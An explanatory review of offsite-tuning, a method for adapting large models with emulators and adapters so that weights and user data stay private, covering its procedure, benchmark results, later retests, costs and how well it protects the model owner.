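# Offsite-Tuning: adapting foundation models without sharing weights or user data

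## The problem offsite-tuning addresses and how it works

Offsite-tuning is a way to adapt a large AI model to a particular task when the model and the training examples belong to different parties and neither wants to share. Xiao, Lin and Han (2023) proposed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Offsite-Tuning*. The model owner sends the data owner a few of the model's real layers and a smaller, weaker stand-in for the rest. The data owner trains the real layers on its own examples and sends them back, and the model owner puts them into the full model. *Offsite-Tuning* claims that this takes fewer computing resources than ordinary adaptation and works nearly as well, that the stand-in does not give the model away, and that the examples stay private.

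### Weights, layers and gradients

A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which store what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and knows how the calculation fits together can run, copy or alter the model. So a company that has spent heavily on training a model often keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through a service. Such a model is called closed-weight.

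Most large language models are transformers, and a transformer is mainly a stack of layers that share one design but have different weights. The model first turns each token of the text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers. Each layer takes these lists from the layer before it, mixes information between tokens in one block, and processes each token separately in a second block. After the last layer, the model converts the lists into its answer. Each layer adds a correction to the lists it receives rather than computing new ones, so neighbouring layers work on rather similar inputs. Offsite-tuning depends on this similarity.

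During training, a program runs an example through the model and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly. It adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this with more examples. The gradient calculation starts at the output and works backwards, multiplying in a factor for each layer it crosses, so the gradient for an early layer depends on every layer between it and the output.

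Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on examples of one task. If Θ stands for the model's weights and D for the examples, fine-tuning means finding the change Δ that minimizes the loss of Θ + Δ on D.

### Uploading the data or handing over the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning requires the model's weights and the training examples to be in the same place. In early 2023, a hospital that wanted to adapt a closed-weight model to its patient records therefore had two bad options: send the records to the model's owner, or persuade the owner to share the weights.

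A data owner could upload its records to the model's owner. OpenAI already sold fine-tuning this way. Customers uploaded files of their data, and the company did the training, which they could not see. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *FedBiOT* that this does not suit users with privacy concerns, and that data protection laws make sharing difficult for some businesses. Labelled examples can also be worth a lot of money.

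Alternatively, the model owner could give customers the weights, but it would then be giving away everything its investment produced. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost more than $4 million to train. Few customers could have used its weights anyway, because its 175 billion parameters fill 350 GB of GPU memory before any training starts.

LoRA greatly reduces the number of trained parameters by leaving the original weights fixed and training small additions to them. But the gradient for those additions still has to pass through the entire model, so the whole model must be where the data are. Wu and colleagues put the memory needed just to load LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters, at 28 GB in full precision. *Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models with Layer Dropout* (2025) reports that LoRA-type methods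 need about 20 GB to fine-tune a model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to every participant, each participant trains its copy on its own data, and the server averages the returned copies into a new model for the next round. Participants don't have to share their data, but each one receives a full copy of the model and has to train it.

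Xiao and colleagues wanted a substitute model, with weights Θ*, that is small and weak enough for the model owner to be willing to share. The data owner trains some of its layers and learns a change in their weights, Δ*. If the substitute is good enough, adding Δ* to the original weights Θ should give nearly the same result as fine-tuning the original model directly. To make this addition possible, the layers that the data owner trains must be exact copies of layers in the original model, though the other layers can differ.

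### The procedure

1. The model owner divides the stack of layers into three consecutive parts: the first few layers, A1; the middle, E; and the last few layers, A2. In their language-model experiments Xiao and colleagues put two layers in A1 and two in A2. Together A1 and A2 form the adapter. (Elsewhere in machine learning the word often means a small added module.)
2. The model owner compresses E into something smaller and less capable, the emulator E*.
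3. It sends A1, E* and A2 to the data owner.
4. The data owner runs its examples through A1, E* and A2 in turn, computes the loss, and updates the weights of A1 and A2 only. E* stays as it was.
5. The data owner returns the trained A1 and A2. The examples do not travel.
6. The model owner puts the trained A1 and A2 on either side of the original E and runs the result, the plug-in model.

The data owner also keeps a copy of the trained adapter joined to the emulator. This tuned emulator is a complete model that the data owner can run locally.

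The exchange happens once in each direction, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *CRaSh*, contrast with the many rounds of federated learning. Someone who fine-tunes a model normally tries several settings, especially learning rates, and keeps the version that scores best. But the data owner cannot score the plug-in model because it does not have E, so it has to choose by the tuned emulator's score and hope that the two models' scores agree. Xiao and colleagues followed the same rule in their experiments because a real customer would have no alternative.

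Offsite-tuning trains layers at both ends of the stack because early and late layers represent text at different levels of abstraction, and the adapter has to serve many kinds of tasks. In the 2023 tests, this worked clearly better than training the same number of layers at one end. Wu and colleagues nevertheless chose to train only the last two or four layers, which takes less memory because training then needs to store intermediate results for those layers alone.

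In OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer open model from Meta, the four adapter layers contain 201 million parameters, compared with 1,208 million for fine-tuning the full model. The data owner can also apply LoRA inside these four layers, which reduces the number of trained parameters to 590,000.

### Why the gradient is only approximate

For an example x, the full model computes A2(E(A1(x))). At the data owner's end the calculation is A2(E*(A1(x))), and the swap disturbs the training of both ends. A2 receives different numbers from E* than it would have received from E, so its gradient comes out somewhat wrong. For A1 there is a second source of error, because its gradient has to come back through the middle. Write h₁ for the output of A1, h₂ for the output of the middle part, and w₁ for a weight in A1. By the chain rule of calculus,

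$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_2}\cdot\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}\cdot\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial w_1}$$

The factor in the centre describes how the middle part's output responds to its input. The data owner can compute it only for E*. The factor on the left changes too, since it depends on h₂.

As a toy example, suppose each part of the model multiplies its input by one number: A1 by 1, E by 2, and A2 by 1. The input is 1, the right answer is 3, and the loss is the squared error. The full model outputs 2, and the gradient for A1's number is 2 × (2 − 3) × 2 = −4. The gradient is negative, so raising the number lowers the loss, and training raises it. If an emulator that multiplies by 1.5 replaces E, the gradient becomes 2 × (1.5 − 3) × 1.5 = −4.5. Its size is wrong, but it has the same sign, so the step still helps the full model. If the emulator multiplies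 by −1 instead, the gradient is 2 × (−1 − 3) × (−1) = +8, so training lowers A1's number and makes the full model worse.

Xiao and colleagues therefore need the emulator to give only rough gradient directions, but they offer no theory of how much error is acceptable. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, later supplied part of one by treating compression as an error added to the middle weights and estimating how far that error shifts the gradient. The errors can also add up during training. *FedSODA* (2025), which proposes a different way of choosing the layers to keep, attributes a sharp drop in performance to this buildup.

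So the emulator must approximate E well, but not too well. If E* were identical to E, the gradient would be exact, but the model owner would have given away its model. Even a much less accurate emulator may, once tuned, do the job well enough that the customer keeps it and never comes back for the plug-in model. This ruled out pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, because Xiao and colleagues found that both left little difference between the tuned emulator and the plug-in model. Deleting whole layers produced a clear difference and also gave the best plug-in model, so they built the method on that.

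### Choosing the layers to keep

The deletion method, layer-drop, keeps an evenly spaced selection of the middle layers and discards the rest. If there are m middle layers, numbered from 0, and the model owner wants to keep k of them, the stride is (m − 1)/(k − 1). The algorithm multiplies the stride by each whole number from 0 to k − 1 and keeps the layer whose number is nearest to each product. It always keeps the first and last middle layers, which Xiao and colleagues found beneficial.

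Four of OPT-1.3B's 24 layers form the adapter, which leaves 20 in the middle, numbered 0 to 19. Xiao and colleagues keep eight of these, so the stride between kept layers is 19/7, or about 2.71.

| Step | Step × 19/7 | Middle layer kept | Position in the full model (1 to 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.71 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.43 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 8.14 | 8 | 11 |
| 4 | 10.86 | 11 | 14 |
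| 5 | 13.57 | 14 | 17 |
| 6 | 16.29 | 16 | 19 |
| 7 | 19 | 19 | 22 |

Xiao and colleagues round to the nearest whole number. The *FedBiOT* version of the algorithm rounds down, so from the same 20 layers it would keep layers 0, 2, 5, 8, 10, 13, 16 and 19. The difference is slight, and both versions drop 12 middle layers.

The data owner thus holds 12 of the model's 24 layers: two from the start, eight from the middle and two from the end, an arrangement written as 2-8-2 in the literature. At about 50 million parameters a layer, that is about 600 million parameters. The share varies between the models in the 2023 experiments. The data owner holds 20 of 48 layers for GPT-2-XL, 16 of 30 for BLOOM-7.1B, and 22 of 32, more than two thirds, for OPT-6.7B.

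A network can still work after some of its layers are removed, partly because each layer adds only a correction to what it receives. Zhang and colleagues compared the internal representations of text at successive layers in several models and found that, from about the fifth layer on, those at neighbouring layers are highly similar. If one layer is removed, the next still gets roughly the kind of input it had before. The missing corrections do matter, though, and a model owner that wants a better emulator has to train it.

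That training is distillation: the model owner adjusts the emulator until its outputs resemble those of the original middle part. The loss is the mean squared error between the two,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\| E^*(x_i) - E(x_i)\right\|^2$$

where x_i is what A1 produces from the i-th piece of text and N is the number of pieces. The eight layers left by layer-drop serve as the starting point, and distillation then changes their weights. Without it, the middle layers that the data owner receives are the model's own, unaltered.

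The model owner pays for distillation and is the only one who can do it, because it requires E. Distillation uses general pre-training text rather than the customer's examples, which the model owner never sees. Wu and colleagues object that an emulator that closely imitates E on general text may imitate it less well on the legal or medical text the customer trains on.

Xiao and colleagues distilled emulators for their two language models under two billion parameters, in one pass over a thirtieth of the Pile, a large public collection of text. For the models of about seven billion parameters, they lacked the computing power to do this and used layer-drop alone. They argue that model owners should be able to distill emulators because it takes a small fraction of the computation of pre-training, but they also list as a limitation that it may take too much for larger models. Yao and colleagues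 consider this computation an obstacle to practical use, and several later methods do not require distillation.

### Three conditions for success

Xiao and colleagues set three conditions that the method has to meet on a given task:

- The plug-in model scores higher than the original model does without any fine-tuning (its zero-shot performance). Otherwise the exercise was pointless.
- The plug-in model scores higher than the tuned emulator. Otherwise the data owner could keep the emulator and do without the model owner.
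- The plug-in model scores about as high as the original model after full fine-tuning. Otherwise the customer pays for privacy with a worse product.

Two of the three conditions, beating zero-shot performance and coming close to full fine-tuning, test whether the method is useful. The third, that the plug-in model beats the tuned emulator, tests protection, but only for the model owner. None of the conditions sets a numerical threshold, so the plug-in model passes the protection test even if it leads the tuned emulator by a single point, and readers can decide for themselves what counts as "about as high" as full fine-tuning.

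Comparing a plug-in model with full fine-tuning also combines two separate losses. The plug-in model may do worse because the emulator's gradients were poor, or because training four layers cannot achieve everything that training 24 can. A perfect emulator would remove only the first loss. Yao and colleagues define a narrower comparison, against the same adapter layers trained around the real E, which isolates the loss caused by compression.

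None of the conditions concerns the data owner's privacy. Xiao and colleagues infer that privacy from the design, since the examples never leave the data owner's machines and the model owner never sees them. They ran no experiment to check this. The data owner does send back weights computed from those examples, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not fully demonstrated that neither the model nor the data leaks. They leave for later research whether someone could reconstruct the full model or the training data from the adapter and the emulator.

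## How accurate the adapted models are and what the method saves

In the 2023 experiments, offsite-tuning on small models came close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning. Groups that later tried it on newer and larger models found much smaller gains. The difference seems to come mostly from distillation, which was not used in some later tests, and from a comparison missing from the 2023 experiments on larger models.

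### The 2023 results

Xiao and colleagues tested four language models on eight question-answering benchmarks, which cover school science, everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and factual knowledge. They also measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the full model, but only for GPT-2-XL and OPT-1.3B, the two models that had distilled emulators.

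The accuracy columns below are averages over the eight question-answering tests, in percent. The last column gives WikiText perplexity for the zero-shot, plug-in and fully fine-tuned models, in that order.

| Model | Emulator | Zero-shot | Plug-in | Full fine-tuning | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | Distilled | 41.9 | 48.3 | 49.9 | 20.44, 14.94, 13.58 |
| OPT-1.3B | Distilled | 42.5 | 49.0 | 49.9 | 31.48, 13.15, 12.52 |
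| OPT-6.7B | Layer-drop only | 48.4 | 53.0 | Not run | 24.24, 10.78, not run |
| BLOOM-7.1B | Layer-drop only | 46.0 | 52.1 | Not run | 15.34, 14.58, not run |

Offsite-tuning improved OPT-1.3B by 6.5 points, compared with 7.4 for full fine-tuning. On four of the eight tests, its plug-in model scored slightly higher than the fully fine-tuned one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model of this size has more weights than a small task needs, so training all of them may not help.

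The two larger models also improved, but without a full fine-tuning baseline, it is unclear how much of the possible improvement they achieved. The requirement that the plug-in model roughly match full fine-tuning was therefore not tested at seven billion parameters.

One test, WebQuestions, also has a large effect on these averages. It requires short factual answers, with no options to choose from. OPT-1.3B's score on it rose from 4.6% to 26.2%, which makes up about two fifths of the model's total gain over the eight tests. Yao and colleagues later found that LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, two Meta models, score 0.0% on WebQuestions before any tuning and 27.3% and 35.4% after offsite-tuning. Models of that size surely learned some of the answers in pretraining, so part of the gain probably comes from learning what form the answer should take. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions,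 LLaMA-13B did not improve (43.9% before and 43.8% after).

Xiao and colleagues also adapted two image models with about a billion parameters each, CLIP and EVA, to six image-classification tasks. No plug-in score was more than 1.4 points below the score for full fine-tuning. But all the scores were above 90%, and the paper includes no zero-shot figures, so it is hard to say how much the tuning contributed.

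### What distillation and the choice of layers contribute

Distillation accounts for a good part of the 2023 results. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the OPT-1.3B tests with an undistilled emulator, the plug-in average fell from 49.0 to 46.5. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison on WikiText, GPT-2-XL reached a perplexity of 14.94 with distillation and 19.69 without it, which is only slightly better than the untouched model's 20.44. Distillation mattered much less for OPT-1.3B (13.15 with it and 14.63 without), although its emulator kept a similar share of the middle layers.

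Xiao and colleagues chose to train two layers at each end of the model because training more did little to close the remaining gap with full fine-tuning.

Using LoRA inside the adapter barely changed perplexity, which went from 14.94 to 14.84 for GPT-2-XL and from 13.15 to 13.20 for OPT-1.3B. BitFit, which trains only the constants that a layer adds to its results, raised perplexity to 18.75 and 17.88 respectively.

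Better compression can make up for the lack of distillation. Yao and colleagues report an OPT-1.3B average of 49.8 for their method, which does not train the emulator, and 49.9 for *ScaleOT* (2024), which does. Both match full fine-tuning.

### Why a transferred adapter can work

It isn't obvious that layers trained around one middle part should work around a different one. Zhang and colleagues offer the most detailed explanation, based on how similar the layers are and where training ends up.

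Offsite-Tuning reports that the layers of large enough models fall into blocks of similar layers. In the 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, for example, layers 5 to 20 resemble one another, as do layers 25 to 40. The blocks appeared at about ten billion parameters on science questions and at 1.3 billion on WikiText. Layers inside a block should therefore be the safest to drop.

The method, CRaSh, repeatedly merges the most similar neighbouring layers into clusters, keeps one layer from each cluster, and runs that layer again in place of each one it removed. The emulator therefore has as many layers as the original but fewer distinct weights. CRaSh also spreads the four trained layers evenly through the stack. Without distillation, CRaSh raised the plug-in average from 46.5 to 48.4 on OPT-1.3B, from 53.0 to 55.3 on OPT-6.7B, and from 55.3 to 57.1 on LLaMA-7B.

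However, the clustering itself may contribute little to the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues left out the repeated layers on OPT-1.3B, the average dropped to 46.2. Evenly spaced layers, with the same arrangement of trained layers, averaged 46.7. So the improvement on this model came from repeating layers to restore the depth. Clustering might still help in larger models, since OPT-1.3B is smaller than those that showed the blocks on science questions.

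The other half of the explanation concerns the loss, which can be pictured as the height of a landscape where each point is one setting of the weights. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and moves downhill. Zhang and colleagues found that the pre-trained weights already lie in a low basin and that both CRaSh and full fine-tuning end up in the same basin. They also mixed the two sets of trained weights in different proportions and found no high ridge between them. Yao and colleagues saw the same pattern with their method.

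In such a landscape, rough directions can be good enough. An emulator of OPT-6.7B with only six layers, four trained and two frozen, produced an adapter that improved the 32-layer model. But the untuned model also lies in that basin, so finding the plug-in model there shows that the transfer does no great damage but is little evidence of how much of the possible improvement the customer gets.

### Retests on newer models

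Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured that improvement in *FedProxy* and found it small. They used offsite-tuning as a baseline for their own method, testing it on LLaMA2-7B and a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions. With 30% of the model compressed away, offsite-tuning raised LLaMA2-7B's average score on four question-answering tests from 46.0% zero-shot to 48.2%. Central fine-tuning, which trains the full model on all the data in one place, reached 65.9%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, offsite-tuning raised the score from 30.8% to 32.2%, compared with 78.3% for central fine-tuning. Mistral-7B averaged 60.2% zero-shot, 62.5% with offsite-tuning and 69.4% with central fine-tuning. At 50% compression, both models gained even less from offsite-tuning.

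Fan and colleagues also tested two versions of offsite-tuning for several data owners. In FedOT, the owners train copies of the adapter and a server averages them. In FedBiOT, Wu and colleagues' method, the server also keeps readjusting the emulator. With LLaMA2-7B, FedOT scored 48.3% and FedBiOT 46.4% on the question-answering tests, no real improvement over ordinary offsite-tuning.

FedProxy reached 62.6%. It removes the layers that change their input least, trains LoRA additions throughout the remaining model, and puts all the trained layers back in their original positions. Since FedProxy also trains without some layers, missing layers alone cannot explain why offsite-tuning did so badly. However, FedProxy trains about four times as many parameters as FedOT, so it requires more resources from the data owner.

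These results conflict with those of 2023 less than they seem to. The two studies share three tests: OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Offsite-tuning raised LLaMA2-7B's scores on them by about 4, 1 and 2 points, and in 2023 it had raised OPT-6.7B's by about 6, 1 and 3. The new figures look worse largely because Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned the full model, which gained about 20, 4 and 7 points.

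Distillation probably explains much of the rest. Across those three tests, offsite-tuning gave LLaMA2-7B 23% of the gain from fine-tuning the full model. For OPT-1.3B, the share was 75% with a distilled emulator and 23% when Zhang and colleagues skipped distillation. Fan and colleagues do not mention distilling the emulator for their baseline.

Their use of LoRA in the adapter is a less likely cause, since it hardly worsened results on WikiText in 2023. The training settings are a more likely one. Fan and colleagues list a single learning rate, whereas Xiao and colleagues tried five, the highest six times as large. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, offsite-tuning left LLaMA2-7B at 49.4%, no better than guessing. FedBiOT also trains four layers but reached 90.0%. Four layers are evidently enough for this task, so the offsite-tuning baseline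 may simply have been trained badly.

A retest on a different kind of model also found small gains. *EMLoC* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied undistilled offsite-tuning to InternVL2.5-8B, which answers questions about images. With an emulator about half the model's size, the plug-in model scored below the untuned model on four of seven tests. Three of those four left little room for improvement, since even fine-tuning the full model added about a point or less. But on the fourth, which tests understanding of web pages, offsite-tuning scored 76.1%, against 76.5% for the untuned model and 87.4% for LoRA on the full model. The table includes the average for the three specialized tests, which cover medical images, web pages and food from different cultures.

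| Test | Emulator | Zero-shot | Offsite-tuning | Full model tuned | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, eight tests (Xiao and colleagues) | Distilled | 42.5 | 49.0 | 49.9 | 88% |
| OPT-1.3B, eight tests (Zhang and colleagues) | Not distilled | 42.5 | 46.5 | 49.9 | 54% |
| LLaMA2-7B, four tests (Fan and colleagues) | No distillation mentioned | 46.0 | 48.2 | 65.9 | 11% |
| Mistral-7B, four tests (Fan and colleagues) | No distillation mentioned | 60.2 | 62.5 | 69.4 | 26% |
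| InternVL2.5-8B, three tests (Lin and colleagues) | Not distilled | 56.1 | 57.7 | 64.6 | 19% |

The tests in *FedSODA*, which used distilled emulators, gave more favourable results. On LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, FedOT scored 1.6 to 5.2 points below LoRA on the full model in school mathematics, SST-2 and yes/no questions. FedBiOT scored within two points of LoRA for every model and task. In a separate test of FedSODA's own method, distilling the emulator before training added 4.3 to 6.5 points on the yes/no questions.

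That comparison doesn't include zero-shot scores, though, so the models may have started out close to the full fine-tuning score. The baseline also looks weak in places. LoRA on the full Mistral-7B reached only 77.5% on SST-2, while Fan and colleagues measured 86.7% for the instruction-trained version before any fine-tuning.

The 2023 results come from the inventors of offsite-tuning, and all three retests come from groups promoting a competing method. None of these studies compares a distilled emulator with both the untuned and the fully tuned model at seven billion parameters or more. That comparison would settle most of the disagreement. Until someone makes it, a customer with a large model and an undistilled emulator should expect a modest improvement, and perhaps none.

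### Speed, memory and the owner's costs

Xiao and colleagues report that offsite-tuning plus LoRA is 6.5 times faster than full fine-tuning and uses 5.6 times less memory. They measured both on GPT-2-XL, using a single A6000 graphics card and one 512-token example at a time.

| Method | GPT-2-XL, tokens per second | GPT-2-XL, memory (MB) | OPT-1.3B, tokens per second | OPT-1.3B, memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
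| Full fine-tuning | 957 | 39,922 | 1,316 | 30,458 |
| LoRA on the full model | 1,992 | 17,113 | 3,379 | 12,470 |
| Offsite-tuning | 4,905 | 8,966 | 5,207 | 9,336 |
| Offsite-tuning with LoRA | 6,257 | 7,155 | 8,525 | 6,192 |

LoRA on the full model already provides part of this saving. On GPT-2-XL, offsite-tuning with LoRA is about 3.1 times as fast as LoRA on the full model and uses 2.4 times less memory. On OPT-1.3B, it is 2.5 times as fast and uses 2.0 times less memory. Lin and colleagues found similar savings on InternVL2.5-8B, where LoRA on the full model used 22.3 GB. Offsite-tuning used 13.8 GB and ran 2.2 times as fast with the larger emulator, and used 10.7 GB and ran 3.7 times as fast with the smaller one.

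The savings hold up better than the accuracy. They matter most to someone who could get the weights but lacks the hardware to train the model. A customer of a closed-weight model can't run LoRA on it itself, so it usually uploads its data and lets the model owner do the training. With offsite-tuning, the customer has to do more computing than that.

The savings also depend on how many layers the emulator drops. In the *FedSODA* tests, removing 12 layers from LLaMA3-8B reduced the stored model only from 15.0 GB to 10.1 GB. CRaSh saves memory for weights, but it repeats layers and so runs as many layer computations as the full model, which should remove much of the speed advantage.

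None of these figures includes the computing time the model owner needs for distillation. The owner can use the same emulator for many customers, so distillation need not be repeated for each one. For a sense of scale, further pre-training took Lin and colleagues 214 to 230 GPU-hours, or a little over a day on their eight cards, on versions of InternVL2.5-8B compressed by methods other than layer-drop. That is manageable for a company that trains large models. *FedSODA* describes a less resource-intensive version of distillation that trains only small LoRA additions in a few emulator layers.

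The size of the emulator is a harder limit, because the customer has to run it. Xiao and colleagues concede that even a third of the middle layers would be huge for a model like GPT-3. A third of its 350 GB is more than 100 GB, not counting the extra memory needed for training. A third is also optimistic for an undistilled emulator. In the 2023 tests, the emulator for OPT-6.7B kept 18 of the model's 28 middle layers, and the same proportion of GPT-3 would take up about 225 GB. LLaMA-13B, the largest model on which any of these groups tried offsite-tuning itself, has less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters.

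## Whether the emulator protects the model owner

"Model privacy" in the offsite-tuning literature can mean that the weights stay secret, that the customer cannot rebuild the full model, or that the customer's tuned emulator scores lower than the plug-in model. The experiments measure only the difference in scores, called the protection gap, which ranges from 17 points to almost nothing. Even a wide gap would not show that the weights are secret or that nobody could rebuild the model. Xiao and colleagues sometimes do not separate these meanings, as when they conclude from a gap in perplexity that "the privacy of the full model is still well preserved".

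### How much of the model the customer receives

Without distillation, every layer the customer receives is an exact copy. In the OPT-6.7B test, only ten of the model's 32 layers stayed secret.

After distillation, the middle layers are no longer exact copies, but Xiao and colleagues do not report how far the weights move from the originals. With later methods, the model owner also hands over original weights. GradOT, by Yao and colleagues, removes some units from each layer's second block and leaves the remaining units' weights unchanged.

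Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) object in *PrivTune* that the emulator is so similar in structure to the original model that it puts the owner's rights at risk. They do not test this, since their experiments concern attacks on the customer's data. The owner also has to drop the same layers for every customer, because customers with different layers would together hold more of the model than any one of them does.

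### Whether the customer can keep the emulator instead

Xiao and colleagues claim that a customer cannot get acceptable performance from the emulator, even after fine-tuning it. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on their eight question-answering tests.

| Model | Emulator | Untouched full model | Tuned emulator | Plug-in | Protection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | Distilled | 41.9 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 2.9 |
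| OPT-1.3B | Distilled | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 2.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | Layer-drop only | 48.4 | 35.6 | 53.0 | 17.4 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | Layer-drop only | 46.0 | 42.0 | 52.1 | 10.1 |

The claim holds for the two larger models. The tuned OPT-6.7B emulator scored almost 13 points below the untuned full model, so a customer would have gotten better results from the owner's ordinary service than from keeping the emulator.

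The claim is weak for the distilled emulators. The tuned OPT-1.3B emulator beat the untouched full model by about four points and gave the customer 63% of the improvement that the plug-in model offered. It still led by 49.8 to 47.9 when the unusual WebQuestions test was excluded. On some tests the tuned emulator nearly matched the plug-in model, scoring 92.2% against 92.9% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 38.6% against 38.9% on RACE, which tests reading comprehension.

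In the image tests, the gap was under one point on all six datasets for both models. In three of the twelve comparisons, the tuned emulator beat the full model after full fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues suggest that large and small image models don't differ much on these datasets, and they expect clearer gaps on harder tasks.

Even the OPT-6.7B result depends on the test. On WikiText, the tuned emulator had a perplexity of 13.48, far better than the untuned model's 24.24 and not much worse than the plug-in model's 10.78. A customer who wanted to predict encyclopedia text could have settled for the emulator.

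The 17-point gap may also reflect the damage to one emulator more than what a customer could get from a model of this size. That badly damaged emulator kept 64% of the middle layers. Yao and colleagues later compressed the same model to about 70% of its middle parameters using a different method, and their tuned emulator averaged 50.2.

Deleting evenly spaced layers can easily remove one that the model depends on. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing one layer of OLMo, an open language model, cut its accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. That layer changed its input very little, but later layers amplified the small change.

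### Why a better emulator is harder to protect

An emulator that trains a better adapter is usually also a better model for the user to keep. On WikiText, distilling the emulator lowered the perplexity of GPT-2-XL's plug-in model, but it lowered the tuned emulator's perplexity far more, from 30.48 to 17.64. The gap between the two shrank from 10.8 to 2.7 for GPT-2-XL, and from 3.8 to 2.4 for OPT-1.3B.

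An emulator could in principle be useful for training the adapter and still give poor answers, because training requires only that the loss respond to changes in the adapter's weights in roughly the right way. Three later methods try to build such an emulator.

#### ScaleOT: replacing unimportant layers

*ScaleOT*, which shares several authors with GradOT, uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to choose layers, instead of spacing them evenly as layer-drop does. In a preparatory stage, it repeatedly builds trial networks in which small substitute networks, called harmonizers, replace half of the layers, and it measures each trial network's loss on general text. If a trial network's loss is below the average for its batch, ScaleOT raises the importance scores of the original layers in that network. It trains the harmonizers at the same time.

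The most important layers become the adapter. Harmonizers replace the least important quarter of the model's layers, and the remaining layers go into the emulator after another round of compression. This compression reduces the rank of the matrices in each layer's attention block, which mixes information between tokens. A matrix is a sum of simple components of different sizes, and reducing its rank keeps only the largest. The researchers compressed only the attention block because the tuned emulator then got worse much faster than the plug-in model did. When they also compressed each layer's second block, both got worse quickly.

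On GPT-2-XL, reducing the rank widened the gap between ScaleOT's tuned emulator and the plug-in model from 1.6 points, which is smaller than the original method's gap, to 4.3. The emulator's average score fell from 48.5 to 45.0, while the plug-in model's fell only from 50.1 to 49.3. On OPT-1.3B the gap grew only from 3.2 to 3.7.

The OPT-1.3B results also show that an emulator's score before tuning is a poor measure of protection. Rank reduction lowered the untuned emulator's average from 41.2 to 32.6. The customer's ordinary fine-tuning then closed nearly all of that gap, bringing the scores to 46.2 with rank reduction and 47.1 without it.

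#### GradOT: keeping the gradient while raising the loss

Yao and colleagues wrote the conflict between a useful emulator and a weak one into a formula. Take one weight matrix in the middle of the model. Let δ_i be the change that compression makes to it, and g_i the gradient of the loss ℓ for that matrix. For small changes, calculus gives two approximations:

$$g_i^{\text{compressed}}\approx g_i+H_i\,\delta_i,\qquad \ell^{\text{compressed}}\approx\ell+\sum_i g_i\cdot\delta_i$$

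H_i is the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes when the weights change. Multiplying it by δ_i estimates how far compression shifts the gradient. Multiplying the gradient itself by δ_i estimates how much compression raises the loss. Yao and colleagues want a small shift and a large rise, so they look for the compression with the lowest score:

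$$\text{score}(\delta_i)=\left\|H_i\,\delta_i\right\|_1-\lambda\,g_i\cdot\delta_i$$

The first term adds up the absolute sizes of the estimated gradient shifts. The second rewards a higher loss, and λ sets the weight of that reward. GradOT scores the components of each attention matrix and the units of each second block, then selects which to keep. Compressing OPT-1.3B took about 10 minutes, compared with 60 hours for the original method with distillation.

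The first term estimates the shift in the gradient of the compressed weights as a substitute for the shift in the gradient of the adapter's weights, which the customer trains. Computing the adapter's shift through all the middle layers at once would take too much memory, so Yao and colleagues keep the shift small in each middle layer and rely on the chain rule to keep it small in the adapter too.

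A small-change approximation is also probably unsuited to a method that removes 30 to 40% of the middle parameters. In the toy model from the first section, the middle part multiplies by 2, the right answer is 3, and the squared error is 1. The gradient for the middle number is −2. If compression changes that number to 1.5, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 1, and it actually rises by 1.25. If compression removes the number by setting it to 0, the formula predicts a rise of 4, but the loss rises by 8. The other half of that rise comes from curvature, which the second term of the score leaves out. In a well-trained model the gradient should already be close to zero on typical text, so curvature may account for most of the rise.

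Yao and colleagues always keep the top 5% of each attention matrix's components so that δ_i does not get too large. They checked the loss estimate by adding random noise to OPT-1.3B's middle weights, and the error stayed within 0.02. But random changes partly cancel out, so this is an easier test than removing whole components chosen for their effect on the loss.

The score nevertheless works as a rule of thumb. GradOT's gap averaged 4.4 points over three tests. It averaged 2.7 when Yao and colleagues left the score out for attention and 3.0 when they left it out for the second block. But the conflict remains. On OpenBookQA, raising λ for the second block from 0 to its default of 100 lowered the tuned emulator's accuracy by 2.6 points and the plug-in model's by 2.2, so the gap grew by only 0.4 points, or two of the test's 500 questions.

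The table compares the methods on OPT-1.3B. The untouched model averages 42.5 and full fine-tuning 49.9.

| Method | Tuned emulator | Plug-in | Protection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, distilled | 46.6 | 49.0 | 2.4 |
| Original, layer-drop only | 43.2 | 46.5 | 3.3 |
| ScaleOT | 46.2 | 49.9 | 3.7 |
| CRaSh | 43.6 | 48.4 | 4.8 |
| GradOT | 45.0 | 49.8 | 4.8 |

CRaSh, which repeats the layers it keeps, has the same gap as GradOT, although CRaSh's design includes no term for protection. GradOT's advantage over CRaSh is a better plug-in model. With every method, the tuned emulator outperforms the untuned full model.

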